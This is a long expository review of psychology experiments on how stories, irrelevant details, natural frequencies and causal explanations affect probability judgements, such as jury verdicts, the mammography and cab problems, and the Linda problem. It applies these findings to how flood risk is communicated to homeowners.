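Pennington and Hastie first looked for stories in what jurors said and remembered. In interviews, people who chose different verdicts told different stories about the crime, although they understood the possible verdicts in much the same way. In a memory test, people were more likely to say they had heard a sentence at the trial if it belonged to the story that went with their verdict, even when they hadn't heard it. But people may have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

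To test whether stories cause verdicts, the researchers made one story easier to construct than the other. They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Each side's sentences followed either the sequence of events (story order) or the testimony at the original trial (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

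When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of the students voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. The rate was 59% when both sides used story order and 63% when both used witness order. On average across the other side's two orders, story order raised the conviction rate by a little over 20 points when the prosecution used it and lowered it by about 25 points when the defence did.

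A juror who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would reach the same probability of guilt in all four versions, because the order in which evidence is combined doesn't affect the result. The students' verdicts, however, changed with the order. Nobody can say which verdicts were more accurate, because the case has no known correct answer. Story order may have helped students follow evidence that was scattered across the witnesses' testimony, but it may also have made a weak case look strong. It helped whichever side used it, which makes it useful to lawyers but doesn't show that it makes juries more accurate.

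Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, though they take it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. The result is hard to reconcile with their idea of uniqueness, which implies that two good stories should leave a juror less sure. Perhaps people feel confident when they have understood both sides, even if the choice between them is no easier.

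The experiment compared a story with a jumbled story, not with a list of statistics, so its lesson for publishers is about the order of information. If a flood notice mentions the narrow bridge, then the March snowmelt, and only later that the river backs up behind the bridge, readers have to work out for themselves how the causes connect.

### Predicting marathon times

In *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment?*, Sanfey and Hastie (1998) asked people to predict marathon runners' finishing times from their age, earlier performance, training and motivation. They could then check the predictions against the actual times. They compared eight ways of presenting the information: five kinds of bar graph, a numerical table, a short text and a longer story about the runner's life. People predicted most accurately from the text and the story.

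Sanfey and Hastie also wanted to know how much each person had relied on each fact. People are often poor at reporting this, but a researcher can estimate it from their predictions with regression, a method for fitting an equation to data. For one person who has made predictions about many runners, the equation could be:

predicted time = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × earlier time + b₃ × training + b₄ × motivation

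The researcher finds the values of a and the four b's that best reproduce that person's predictions. If b₂ is 0.5, the person adds half a minute to the prediction for each extra minute in a runner's earlier time, when everything else is the same. Age is measured in years and running time in minutes, so to compare the weights, the researcher must also put them on a common scale, such as the effect of a typical difference between runners.

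Fitting the same equation to the runners' real finishing times gives the weights that best predict them. Someone whose weights are close to these, and who applies them consistently, should predict well. Psychologists call this comparison the lens model.

People who read the text or the story relied more on motivation and earlier performance than people who saw the other formats. Sanfey and Hastie say this fits explanation-based decision making. Motivation and fast earlier runs both help to explain a fast time, and prose makes these connections easy to see. A table has to give motivation as a score, which readers can easily overlook.

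The result is good evidence that a table or graph is not always the best way to present facts for a prediction. It is weaker evidence that stories help, because the brief text also worked well. A few sentences listing a runner's age and training may have no plot, so the benefit could come from using words rather than from narrative. The regression also cannot show how people thought, because someone who imagined a determined runner pushing through the last miles could end up with the same weights as someone who did rough arithmetic.

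Written information doesn't always improve predictions. In *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, Niessen, Kausel and Neumann (2022) had 68 Dutch psychology students predict how real applicants had performed at university. In every condition, the students saw each applicant's school grades and admission test score as numbers. Depending on the condition, they also saw the applicant's personal statement of about 250 words, the rating they had given it about a week earlier, or someone else's rating of it.

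Niessen and colleagues told the students that grades and test scores predicted performance well and personal statements predicted it poorly. The students still found the statements more informative in written form than as ratings, and gave the written versions somewhat more weight. The researchers found no difference in the accuracy of the predictions or in the students' confidence, although they had expected the written statements to reduce accuracy. Each condition produced 680 predictions, but the experiment could still have missed a small loss of accuracy.

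Both experiments suggest that prose can change how much weight people give to a fact. People gave more weight to facts that improved their predictions in the marathon task, but to a poor predictor in the university task, where accuracy did not improve. A format that makes people use a fact more therefore helps only if they would otherwise have used it too little.

### Irrelevant facts and the dilution effect

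A story usually includes details that don't help with the prediction, and these might weaken the influence of the facts that do. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, trace it to 1981 experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, in which people relied less on a useful fact about someone when they also read facts that had no predictive value.

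Peters and Rothbart explain dilution by how typical of a group the person seems. Suppose people hear that a man is a librarian and predict that he reads a great deal. If they also hear that he rides a motorcycle, he may seem less like a librarian, and they may predict less reading. If they hear instead that he wears a cardigan, he may seem more like one. Such details can create, remove or reverse dilution, even if they have no real connection with reading.

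In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) report five experiments using a task with objectively correct answers. They found the usual gap between judgements made with and without irrelevant evidence. Surprisingly, people were fairly accurate when they saw relevant and irrelevant evidence together, but overestimated the strength of the relevant evidence when they saw it alone. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people were filling in the "missing" evidence in a biased way. If so, a more moderate answer after an irrelevant detail may be the better one.

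Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the effect in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*. They asked 796 people to predict students' grades, either from relevant information alone or with irrelevant information added. But Niessen and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which predictions became less accurate when unstructured interviews, a poor predictor, were added to better information. People watched the interviews in one experiment and saw only another person's numerical ratings of them in the other, so a weak predictor can make predictions less accurate even when it is presented as a number.

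In many of these experiments, it is hard to be sure that a fact about a real person is irrelevant. For example, having a motorcycle might be related to how much a librarian reads. A strict test needs facts that the rules of the task make irrelevant.

### One theft, with and without irrelevant clues

Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, ran such a test with 379 people at the University of Siena. One group read about a series of thefts in a small town, committed by one of two suspects. They received clues over ten rounds, and after each clue they moved a slider to show how likely each suspect was to be guilty. Some clues named a suspect who, for example, had gambling debts or had loitered near the victims' houses. Others named nobody, such as a clue that the mayor was offering a reward or that one of the stolen items was an antique necklace.

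The researchers told participants that the clue in each round had a 45% chance of naming the real thief, a 30% chance of naming the innocent suspect and a 25% chance of naming nobody. A clue that named nobody was equally likely whoever was guilty, so by Bayes' rule it should not have changed participants' beliefs about who the thief was.

A second group read the same story and the same clues about the suspects, but instead of the irrelevant clues they received a message saying there was no new information. A third group solved the same problem without a story. They had to work out which of two urns someone was drawing balls from. In each urn, 45% of the balls were its main colour, 30% were the other urn's main colour and 25% were white. The white balls took the place of the irrelevant clues.

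The table gives changes of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| | Story with irrelevant clues | Story with "no information" messages | Urn with white balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 112 | 139 |
| Average size of the change after an uninformative signal (should be 0) | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| How often people changed their answer after such a signal | 76% | 62% | 64% |
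| Average error after an informative signal | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.127 |
| Participants who fitted a pattern of going back to 50% | 37% | 9% | 22% |

In many of the changes, people moved the slider to exactly 50% after an irrelevant clue, even when they had been fairly sure who the thief was. Albertazzi and colleagues call this a belief reset. It is more drastic than ordinary dilution because it removes the effect of the earlier evidence instead of weakening it.

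A short calculation shows how much a reset can discard. Suppose the two suspects start out equally likely, so the odds that the first one is guilty are 1 to 1. A clue naming him is more likely if he is guilty (0.45) than if he is innocent (0.30), so each such clue multiplies the odds by:

0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5

Three clues in a row that name the first suspect raise the odds to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The next clue, that the mayor offers a reward, multiplies the odds by 0.25 ÷ 0.25, or 1, so the probability should stay at 77%. Someone who resets reports 50%. If another clue then names the first suspect, the probability should rise to 84%, but someone who has reset reaches only 60%.

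The lost evidence is slow to replace. If the first suspect is guilty, each round adds an average of only 0.15 more clues naming him than naming the other man. A person who has thrown away a lead of three clues would need another twenty rounds on average to regain it, twice as many as the experiment has.

People seem to have changed their minds when they moved the slider to 50%, though the scoring gave them another possible reason to move it. Participants earned up to 100 points per answer, depending on how close it was to the truth, and an answer of 50% earned 75 points whoever was guilty. Someone who distrusted the stated probabilities might have preferred those guaranteed points. At 77%, switching to 50% would have lowered the score by only about seven points on average, worth seven cents. But when the next informative clue arrived, people didn't go back to their earlier answers. On average,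 their new answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives when starting from 50%, and well away from what it gives when starting from their answer before the reset.

Resets are also not necessarily harmful. Albertazzi and colleagues measured each change against the person's own previous answer, and people in all three groups tended to overreact to informative signals. Suppose the right answer is 60%, and someone jumps to 80% after one clue, then resets to 50% after an irrelevant detail. The reset counts as a 30-point error, even though it brings the person closer to the right answer. An irrelevant detail can offset overconfidence, as it did in the experiments by Sanborn and colleagues.

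Resets do make people's judgements worse when they haven't overreacted. The researchers simulated people who used informative clues perfectly but reset as often as the participants had. The typical simulated reader of the story with irrelevant clues needed 74 clues to become 95% sure of either suspect. The typical simulated reader of the story without irrelevant clues needed 42, close to the 40 needed with Bayes' rule, and the typical simulated person given the urn needed 61.

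The two stories had the same town, suspects and clues about the suspects, but only one included irrelevant details that named nobody. This shows that the irrelevant details were the problem. They also seem to have interfered with people's use of the informative clues, since errors after those clues were larger in the story with the irrelevant details. People can apparently reason about as well within a story as with an urn, as long as the story contains nothing irrelevant.

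After uninformative signals, readers of the story without irrelevant clues did better than the urn group, with average changes of 0.051 against 0.103. This doesn't show that the story helped them reason, because they were told plainly that there was no news, while the urn group saw a white ball and had to remember that it meant nothing. An urn group given the same plain statement might have done equally well. After informative signals, where the comparison is fairer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

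The evidence that the full story was worse than the urn is also mixed. Readers of the story made larger changes, and more of them fitted the pattern of resetting. But when the researchers compared the two groups at the same balance of evidence, there was no statistically significant difference in how often people moved to exactly 50%. Earlier urn experiments also had conflicting results. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, neutral samples pulled people's judgements towards 50% in one experiment, but people in a later one mostly ignored them.

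### Where stories helped and where they hurt

In the marathon task, every fact was relevant, and readers already knew something about how training and motivation affect a race. In the theft task, a quarter of the clues were useless, and readers' knowledge of the world could mislead them. For example, loitering near the victims' houses sounds more suspicious than having money troubles, but the rules gave both clues the same weight.

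The two tasks also call for different kinds of reasoning. Explanation-based decision making is meant for evidence whose parts depend on each other, as in a murder trial. The clues about the theft were independent given who the thief was, so participants didn't need to connect them. They only needed to subtract the number of clues against one suspect from the number against the other, and a tally would have helped them do that better than a story.

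The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that people rely on stories even when a problem calls only for counting. In *A message from psychologists to economists*, Dawes (1999) argues that people often fail to combine probabilities unless a causal story connects them. He imagines a collector who outbids 20 others for a rare stamp at an auction. All 20 valued the stamp less than the collector did, which is a reason to wonder whether the price was too high. Dawes expects the collector to worry less about this than about a single dealer quickly accepting a low offer, because it is easy to imagine that the dealer knows of a flaw.

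If Dawes is right, a story can make people use information they would otherwise neglect. But people can also invent a story for a number that adds no useful information. In his example, 80% of people dream in colour, and couples are no more alike in this than strangers. Both partners dream in colour in 64% of couples (0.8 × 0.8) and neither does in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the partners match in 68% of couples. If one partner dreams in colour, the chance that the other does is still 80%, but Dawes reports that people who are told about the 68% give that as the answer. He suspects that they imagine similar dreamers seeking each other out. Nobody had told them this story, so a publisher can't prevent this kind of error just by leaving stories out.

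Relevance and connection are the most likely explanations for the conflict, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. A good test would be to add a few irrelevant facts to the runners' biographies. If irrelevant details are the problem, people who read the longer biographies should no longer do better than people who read the table.

For the house by the river, this suggests using a number for what people can count, such as how often the river has reached a given height, and a story to explain how causes such as the rain, the snow and the bridge are connected. The story could leave out the bridge's age unless it affects how much water gets through. It can keep a detail that reveals little about the chance of a flood, such as the depth of the water in Ruth Dolan's kitchen, if the reader also needs to know how much damage a flood would do.

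## Experiments on probability problems: frequencies and causes

In the theft experiment, the people who worked with urns made sizeable errors even though they had no story to distract them. People may reason badly with probabilities of every kind, or the usual way of writing probabilities may make the reasoning harder than necessary. If the second explanation is right, a publisher could get some of the benefit people expect from stories by rewriting the numbers. Psychologists have tested this mainly with short word problems that have one right answer.

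### The mammography problem

The best-known of these problems is about breast cancer screening. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a version in which 1% of the 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman with cancer and 9.6% for a woman without it. The task is to estimate the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

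Bayes' rule compares the women who have cancer and test positive with all the women who test positive:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

People usually guess far too high. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report by David Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer given a positive result between 70% and 80%. They had probably confused it with the chance of a positive result given cancer.

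To solve the problem with natural frequencies, start with 1,000 women and keep dividing the same group:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, which is again 7.8%. The reader only has to add 8 and 95, and doesn't need to use the base rate separately because the 8 already reflects how rare cancer is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her life. To judge a new patient with some symptom, she only needs to remember how many people with that symptom had the disease and how many didn't.

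When counts replace percentages, they all have to come from one group. "Of 100 women with cancer, 80 test positive, and of 1,000 women without cancer, 96 do" contains only whole numbers, but the sizes of the two groups don't reflect how common cancer is, so adding 80 and 96 gives a meaningless total.

Percentages can also be easy to use if the publisher chooses the right ones. Suppose the reader learns that 10.3% of all the women test positive and that 0.8% both have cancer and test positive. The reader can then divide 0.8 by 10.3 to get the answer, without multiplying anything first. Much of the trouble in the original problem comes from its three percentages referring to different groups.

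### How much frequencies help

In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's first study, 60 people worked on 15 problems of this type. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the person's written working showed a sound method. With frequencies, people without statistical training reasoned correctly in up to half of all cases. One participant solved problems stated in percentages by drawing a beam, cutting a slice from each end in proportion to the percentages, and comparing the slices, which amounts to Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later reported that frequencies also helped physicians, 46% of whom reached the right answer.

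Later experiments found smaller benefits on average. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, pooled 90 effects from 30 papers. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, correct answers rose from about 4% with probabilities to about 24% with natural frequencies. The advantage was smaller when both versions included a diagram, or when both gave only the two figures needed for the final division.

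The same meta-analysis found that adding a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% when the problem used probabilities, and from 24% to 47% when it used frequencies. On average, then, people did about as well with probabilities and a diagram as with frequencies alone. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) cite these figures in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* to argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the contrast between the two formats.

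The share of people who answered correctly rose substantially, from 4% to 24%, without any characters, plot or appeal to feeling, though about three in four still got the answer wrong.

### Why most people still fail

One reason is that people convert the counts back into probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg to write down every step of their calculations. Most were training to teach mathematics. The students made this conversion in 49% of the problems that gave them counts. Only 9% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 61% of those in which the students kept the counts. When the problem gave probabilities, students switched to counts only 18% of the time, and 53% of those attempts succeeded.

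Weber and colleagues attribute this to the Einstellung effect, a tendency to keep using a familiar method when an easier one is available. German schools teach students to calculate with probabilities, and some students may feel that counting people isn't proper mathematics. Because the students chose their own method, the gap between 9% and 61% could partly reflect differences between those who counted and those who didn't. But mathematical ability probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The strongest group in mathematics got 50% of the problems right, compared with 21% for the others, but used counts no more often.

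Most people haven't studied probability trees for years, and they seem to get stuck earlier. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from a British online panel. When medical problems used natural frequencies in their standard wording, only 1% to 4% of participants solved them, not reliably more than when the problems used probabilities.

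Sirota and colleagues then rewrote the problems without changing the numbers. One problem concerned a prenatal test for Down syndrome. In the standard wording, 12 of every 15 "such women" test positive, and a separate conditional sentence introduces the 799 false positives. The new wording names each group in full and begins the second step with "In addition to those 12 women". Across the experiments, clearer wording raised the share of correct answers to between 10% and 28%.

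In one of these experiments, participants also had to work out "12 out of (12 + 799)", which is the same calculation without the words. About 87% got it right, though only 10% of the same people had solved the problem in words, so their difficulty was evidently in seeing which numbers to add. The clearer wording may have helped partly by giving away the method, since the phrase "in addition" is close to an instruction to add. Participants also earned only about 30 pence for three minutes' work, so they had little reason to struggle with a hard paragraph.

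Fenwick and colleagues describe experiments by Ottley and others that also changed only the text. Some versions included guiding questions and one used a narrative, and the share of correct answers ranged from about 5% to over 40%. A story may therefore work better than a list of figures simply because it is better written.

### Numeracy and training

Natural frequencies help people who are good with numbers the most. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 346 American college students an 11-question numeracy test and two problems, one about a prenatal test and one about drunk driving. Almost nobody solved the problems when they were stated in probabilities. When they were stated in frequencies, 27% and 31% of the more numerate students solved the two problems, compared with 7% and 10% of the less numerate.

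A common mistake was to find the right group but compare it with the wrong total. In the prenatal problem, 189 of 10,000 babies had a positive test result, and 90 of those had Down syndrome. Students often answered "90 out of 10,000" instead of "90 out of 189". They had the counts but hadn't noticed that the question was only about positive results.

Chapman and Liu's result was surprising because a change of format usually affects less numerate people more. They cite research by Ellen Peters and others in which less numerate people rated a risk of 10 in 100 as larger than one of 10%, while more numerate people treated the two as equal. Counts can therefore make a risk feel larger to people who are weak with numbers without making them much better at calculating it. A publisher that switches to counts to help these readers may alarm more of them than it helps.

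Professional experience does not guarantee a correct answer either. In 2006, Bramwell and colleagues tested a prenatal screening problem on obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the women's companions. Presenting the problem in frequencies helped only the obstetricians, and none of the midwives answered correctly.

Training improves people's answers much more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a session in which 160 gynaecologists learned to convert probabilities into natural frequencies. Before the session, 21% could interpret a positive mammogram, and afterwards 87% could. The gains can last. In a study of medical students that Fenwick and colleagues review, 47% of those who had learned to draw frequency trees still solved a problem two months later, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. But people who receive a letter about flood risk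 usually haven't had this kind of training.

### Ecological rationality and nested sets

Psychologists have argued for nearly thirty years about why natural frequencies help. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's ecological rationality account, people evolved to learn from events one after another and to keep a rough tally. Percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. People may be able to reason well about risk, but only from the right input, just as a pocket calculator can multiply but fails if someone enters Roman numerals. Some evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, go further and propose a mental mechanism specialised for frequencies.

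Supporters of the nested-sets account think counts help because readers can see that the 8 women are part of the 103, who are part of the 1,000. They think evolution explains little of this benefit, and that anything else that makes these relations visible should help too. The two accounts also differ on how much effort this takes. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer write in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* that ecological rationality implies that people process frequencies easily and automatically, while nested sets implies that they analyse them.

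Several results favour the nested-sets explanation. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found in 2001 that people also did better when a problem described one person's "chances", as long as the chances were divided up like natural frequencies. In a training study that Fenwick and colleagues review, students who learned from problems about chances improved as much as those who learned from problems about frequencies. Making the icons in a diagram more lifelike made no difference, although more lifelike icons should have helped if people need to picture real individuals. If evolution gave everyone the ability to reason with frequencies, it is also odd that numerate students benefit so much more than others.

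Supporters of the frequency account have answered some of these criticisms. Gary Brase found that people who read "chances" as frequencies were more likely to solve the problem, so the wording may have helped by prompting them to imagine counts. Brase also suggests that numerate people are better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that their account included the relation between groups and subgroups from the start, and that their critics confuse natural frequencies with frequencies in general.

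The two sides now agree on so much that few experiments can decide between them. In Sirota and colleagues' sixth experiment, for example, 23% of people solved a clearly worded problem with counts, and only 4% solved the same problem with percentages. The percentages referred to different groups, and people had to multiply before they could add. Both sides can explain this result. The claim about an evolved mechanism is harder to defend, because people can succeed with probabilities when the layout is good. Fenwick and colleagues cite a study in which advanced medical students solved 73% of problems with probabilities set out in a double tree diagram, and 80% with counts in the same diagram. In another study, people often did better with probabilities than with counts when asked how likely someone was both to have cancer and to test positive.

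Both accounts imply that a publisher should start with one group and divide it. They differ more on the popular claim that a good message must suit fast, intuitive thinking. If the nested-sets account is right, people given natural frequencies still have to deliberate, but they are more likely to reach the correct answer when they do.

### The cab problem

Other experiments keep the percentages but change what causes them. In a problem made famous by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a cab is involved in an accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and in tests the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. In 100 such accidents, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue cabs blue, along with 17 of the 85 green ones. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. Many people answer 80%, which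 ignores the proportions of green and blue cabs in the city.

Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the two companies were the same size but green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. The calculation is identical, but people took more account of the base rate. Unlike a share of the fleet, a share of the accidents suggests that green-cab drivers are reckless. In Kahneman and Tversky's earlier study about engineers and lawyers, people had also neglected a base rate with no causal role. However, Steven Sloman later failed to reproduce the difference between causal and non-causal base rates with one of their problems.

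People may have had a sensible reason to treat the two versions differently. The share of the fleet is a good guide only if green and blue cabs have accidents equally often, which readers of the first version have to assume. The second version gives the accident figures directly. Ignoring the fleet altogether is still a mistake, but a causal base rate can be better evidence, in addition to being easier to fit into a story.

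### A cause for the false positives

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum applied this idea to the mammography problem in 2007. They argued that people start with a mental model of what causes what, then fit the numbers to it. The 80% fits easily because cancer causes positive mammograms, but a bare false-positive rate doesn't fit because nothing in the problem explains why a healthy woman would test positive. Krynski and Tenenbaum therefore told some participants that benign cysts can cause positive results.

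Adding a short causal explanation to the problem raised correct answers from 16% to 42%, according to Fenwick and colleagues. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, reported a rise from about 25% to 45%. On either account, the explanation helped roughly as much as natural frequencies do, even though the problem still used percentages. If the result held up, it would be some of the best evidence that a causal story improves accuracy.

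The claim that causal explanations help people solve these problems has not held up well. Other researchers have found mixed results. In later experiments by Brett Hayes and colleagues, causal information sometimes brought people's estimates closer to the right answer but didn't ensure that they reached it. In Sirota and colleagues' second experiment, some participants learned that harmless gene variants could cause false positives on a test for diabetes. Of these, 3.5% solved the problem, compared with 1.9% of those given no explanation, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Clearer wording, with no explanation, raised the figure to 9.6%. In a parallel experiment, 12.3% of participants succeeded when given the clearer wording, the explanation and a simpler question, which was not reliably better than clearer wording alone.

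Those problems may have been too hard for a fair test. If hardly anyone can follow the text, adding a sentence about genes is unlikely to help. The earlier studies mostly used university students, more of whom could solve the problem to begin with. An explanation may mainly help people who already nearly understand the problem.

A causal explanation may matter more when further evidence arrives. *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty* (Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues, 2014) found that people's estimates over several observations were more stable when they had a causal explanation for false positives. Keeping an estimate stable can be good reasoning. Suppose the woman has a second mammogram, and it is positive too. If false positives happen at random, her chance of cancer rises from 7.8% to about 41%. But if cysts cause the false positives, a cyst that caused one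 would probably cause another, so the second result adds little and her chance stays near 8%.

The same applies to the river alarm, which sounds in 5% of the years without a flood. A second sensor nearby is a useful check if random electrical faults cause the false alarms, but not if the cause is branches caught under the bridge, which raise the water level around both sensors. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, so readers need to know the cause to judge how much a second alarm should worry them.

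A problem's subject can also affect people's answers when it shouldn't. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage reanalysed 1,773 answers to 19 problems, on topics ranging from HIV tests to defective soap containers. Features such as how much was at stake usually influenced the answers more when the numbers were percentages than when they were natural frequencies. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people rely more on the story when they can't make sense of the numbers.

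### Learning from described and experienced risks

All these problems summarize a risk, but outside the laboratory people often learn about risks one case at a time. Sirota and colleagues point out that, in existing research, people who see cases in sequence, often with feedback, tend to make estimates close to those given by Bayes' rule, while people who read a summary of the same kind of information tend to make large errors.

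In 2017, Bonnie Armstrong and Julia Spaniol compared people who read natural frequencies with people who saw information about individual patients one at a time. The second group neglected the base rate less. Sirota and colleagues suspect that reading explains part of the gap, because the people with the written summary had far more text to understand. Physically handling the information may also help. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people reasoned better when they could move a pack of cards around, whether the problem used frequencies or probabilities.

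A computer can simulate a thousand mortgages, far more than anyone could take out in a lifetime. Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer tested the use of simulation in 2011 with seven well-known probability problems. Participants could run a simulation as often as they liked and watch the outcomes one by one. After using it, even those with little statistical training gave accurate answers, and many preferred the simulation to a description.

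A simulation shows particular events in order, as a story does, but unlike Ruth Dolan's story it also shows the dry years as often as the model predicts them. A homeowner who watched 100 simulated thirty-year mortgages would see about 26 with at least one flood and 74 without.

The publisher still has to choose what to simulate. If homeowners watch 100 single years instead, each with a 1% chance of flooding, about 37% of them will see no flood (0.99 to the power of 100) and may conclude that the house is safe. Real experience is a worse guide, because each household gets only one run, and in most runs the river never floods.

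### What a better number can replace

A better numerical format can provide much of the accuracy that people hope to get from a causal story. One supposed strength of stories is that they show how facts are connected, and natural frequencies do this for the facts that matter in the calculation. In the one experiment here that compared clear wording with a causal explanation, clear wording helped more. However, none of these experiments compared natural frequencies with a full anecdote or scenario, and participants had to calculate something that a publisher could have calculated for them.

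Sirota and colleagues recommend giving people the final probability, with an explanation of how it was reached. For the river alarm, the notice could say that a flood comes in about 14% of the years with an alarm, or 80 out of every 575. The homeowner doesn't need Bayes' rule to understand this, and a sceptical reader can check the division. The 26% chance of a flood over thirty years needs no further calculation either. A causal story is still useful for explaining when these figures would stop being right, for instance if the council widens the bridge.

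## Experiments in which a story distorts a probability

When a publisher prints a story next to a correct figure, readers may rely on the story and neglect the figure. Psychologists began to document this in the 1970s, using short descriptions of people that contained little or no useful evidence.

### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

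Bayes' rule gives a prediction for this experiment even if nobody knows how typical of an engineer Jack is. His description should multiply both groups' odds by the same amount, as a clue does in the theft experiment. The second group's odds should therefore stay larger than the first group's by a factor of:

(70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) ≈ 5.4

If the first group put the chance that Jack is an engineer at 50%, the second should put it at about 84%. Across the five descriptions, estimates averaged 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

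A more striking result came from the description of a man called Dick, who was 30, married, able, popular with his colleagues and likely to succeed. None of this helps to tell a lawyer from an engineer, so the two groups should have answered with their base rates, 30% and 70%, but the typical answer in both was 50%. When the researchers asked about a man with no description, people answered 30% and 70%. They could use the base rate, but they dropped it once they had a description, even an uninformative one. The belief resets in the theft experiment came after irrelevant details in much the same way.

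Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture, a habit they called the representativeness heuristic. In another of their studies, 114 graduate students in psychology read about Tom W., a tidy and rather cold young man with a taste for corny puns. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. Other participants had guessed that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in those two fields. The psychology students relied on the description, which came from projective personality tests, even though they thought predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

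*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) disputes how general this neglect is, arguing that it depends on how people picture the problem. The proportions of engineers and lawyers matter only if someone drew the descriptions at random, and the original participants had just the experimenters' word for that. They had reason to doubt it, since Kahneman and Tversky wrote Dick's description to be uninformative. When people drew the descriptions themselves, they used the base rates more. The small difference between 50% and 55% was also statistically reliable, so the base rate had some influence even in the original study. The problems about accountants and boxers suggest that people can also notice an extreme base rate quickly.

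A flood notice differs from these problems because a model can combine the base rate with the facts about the house before anyone reads the result. Readers may not realise that they have nothing left to combine. If the model has already used the height of the ground to arrive at 1%, a reader who learns that the house stands on low ground may raise the estimate a second time. Anyone who prints a causal story beside a prediction should therefore state which facts in the story the model has already used.

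### Linda and the conjunction rule

Base-rate neglect concerns how people combine a description with a number. The conjunction fallacy can occur without any numbers. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A flood caused by snowmelt can't be more likely than a flood, because every year in which snowmelt floods the house is a year in which the house floods. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second.

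Critics reply that the students may have understood the words differently from the experimenters. Someone who sees both options may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "a good fit with what I've just read". Gigerenzer (1991) objected to both the conjunction and the base-rate findings, partly because many statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, not to a single case such as Linda.

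Wording explains part of the effect. When the first statement read "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still rated the second as more likely. When students had to choose which statement to bet on, 56% chose the second. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the second statement as more likely.

That explanation doesn't easily fit all the results, though. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose appeared. The question did not contain the word "probability" or the word "and". One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could appear only if the shorter one did. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence,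 apparently because its mix of colours seemed closer to the die's.

In one experiment, students considered a man from a health survey, Mr F., and 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In a second experiment, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., and the error rate fell to 29%. Each fact was as likely as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. A causal link between two facts can apparently make people overestimate the probability that both are true.

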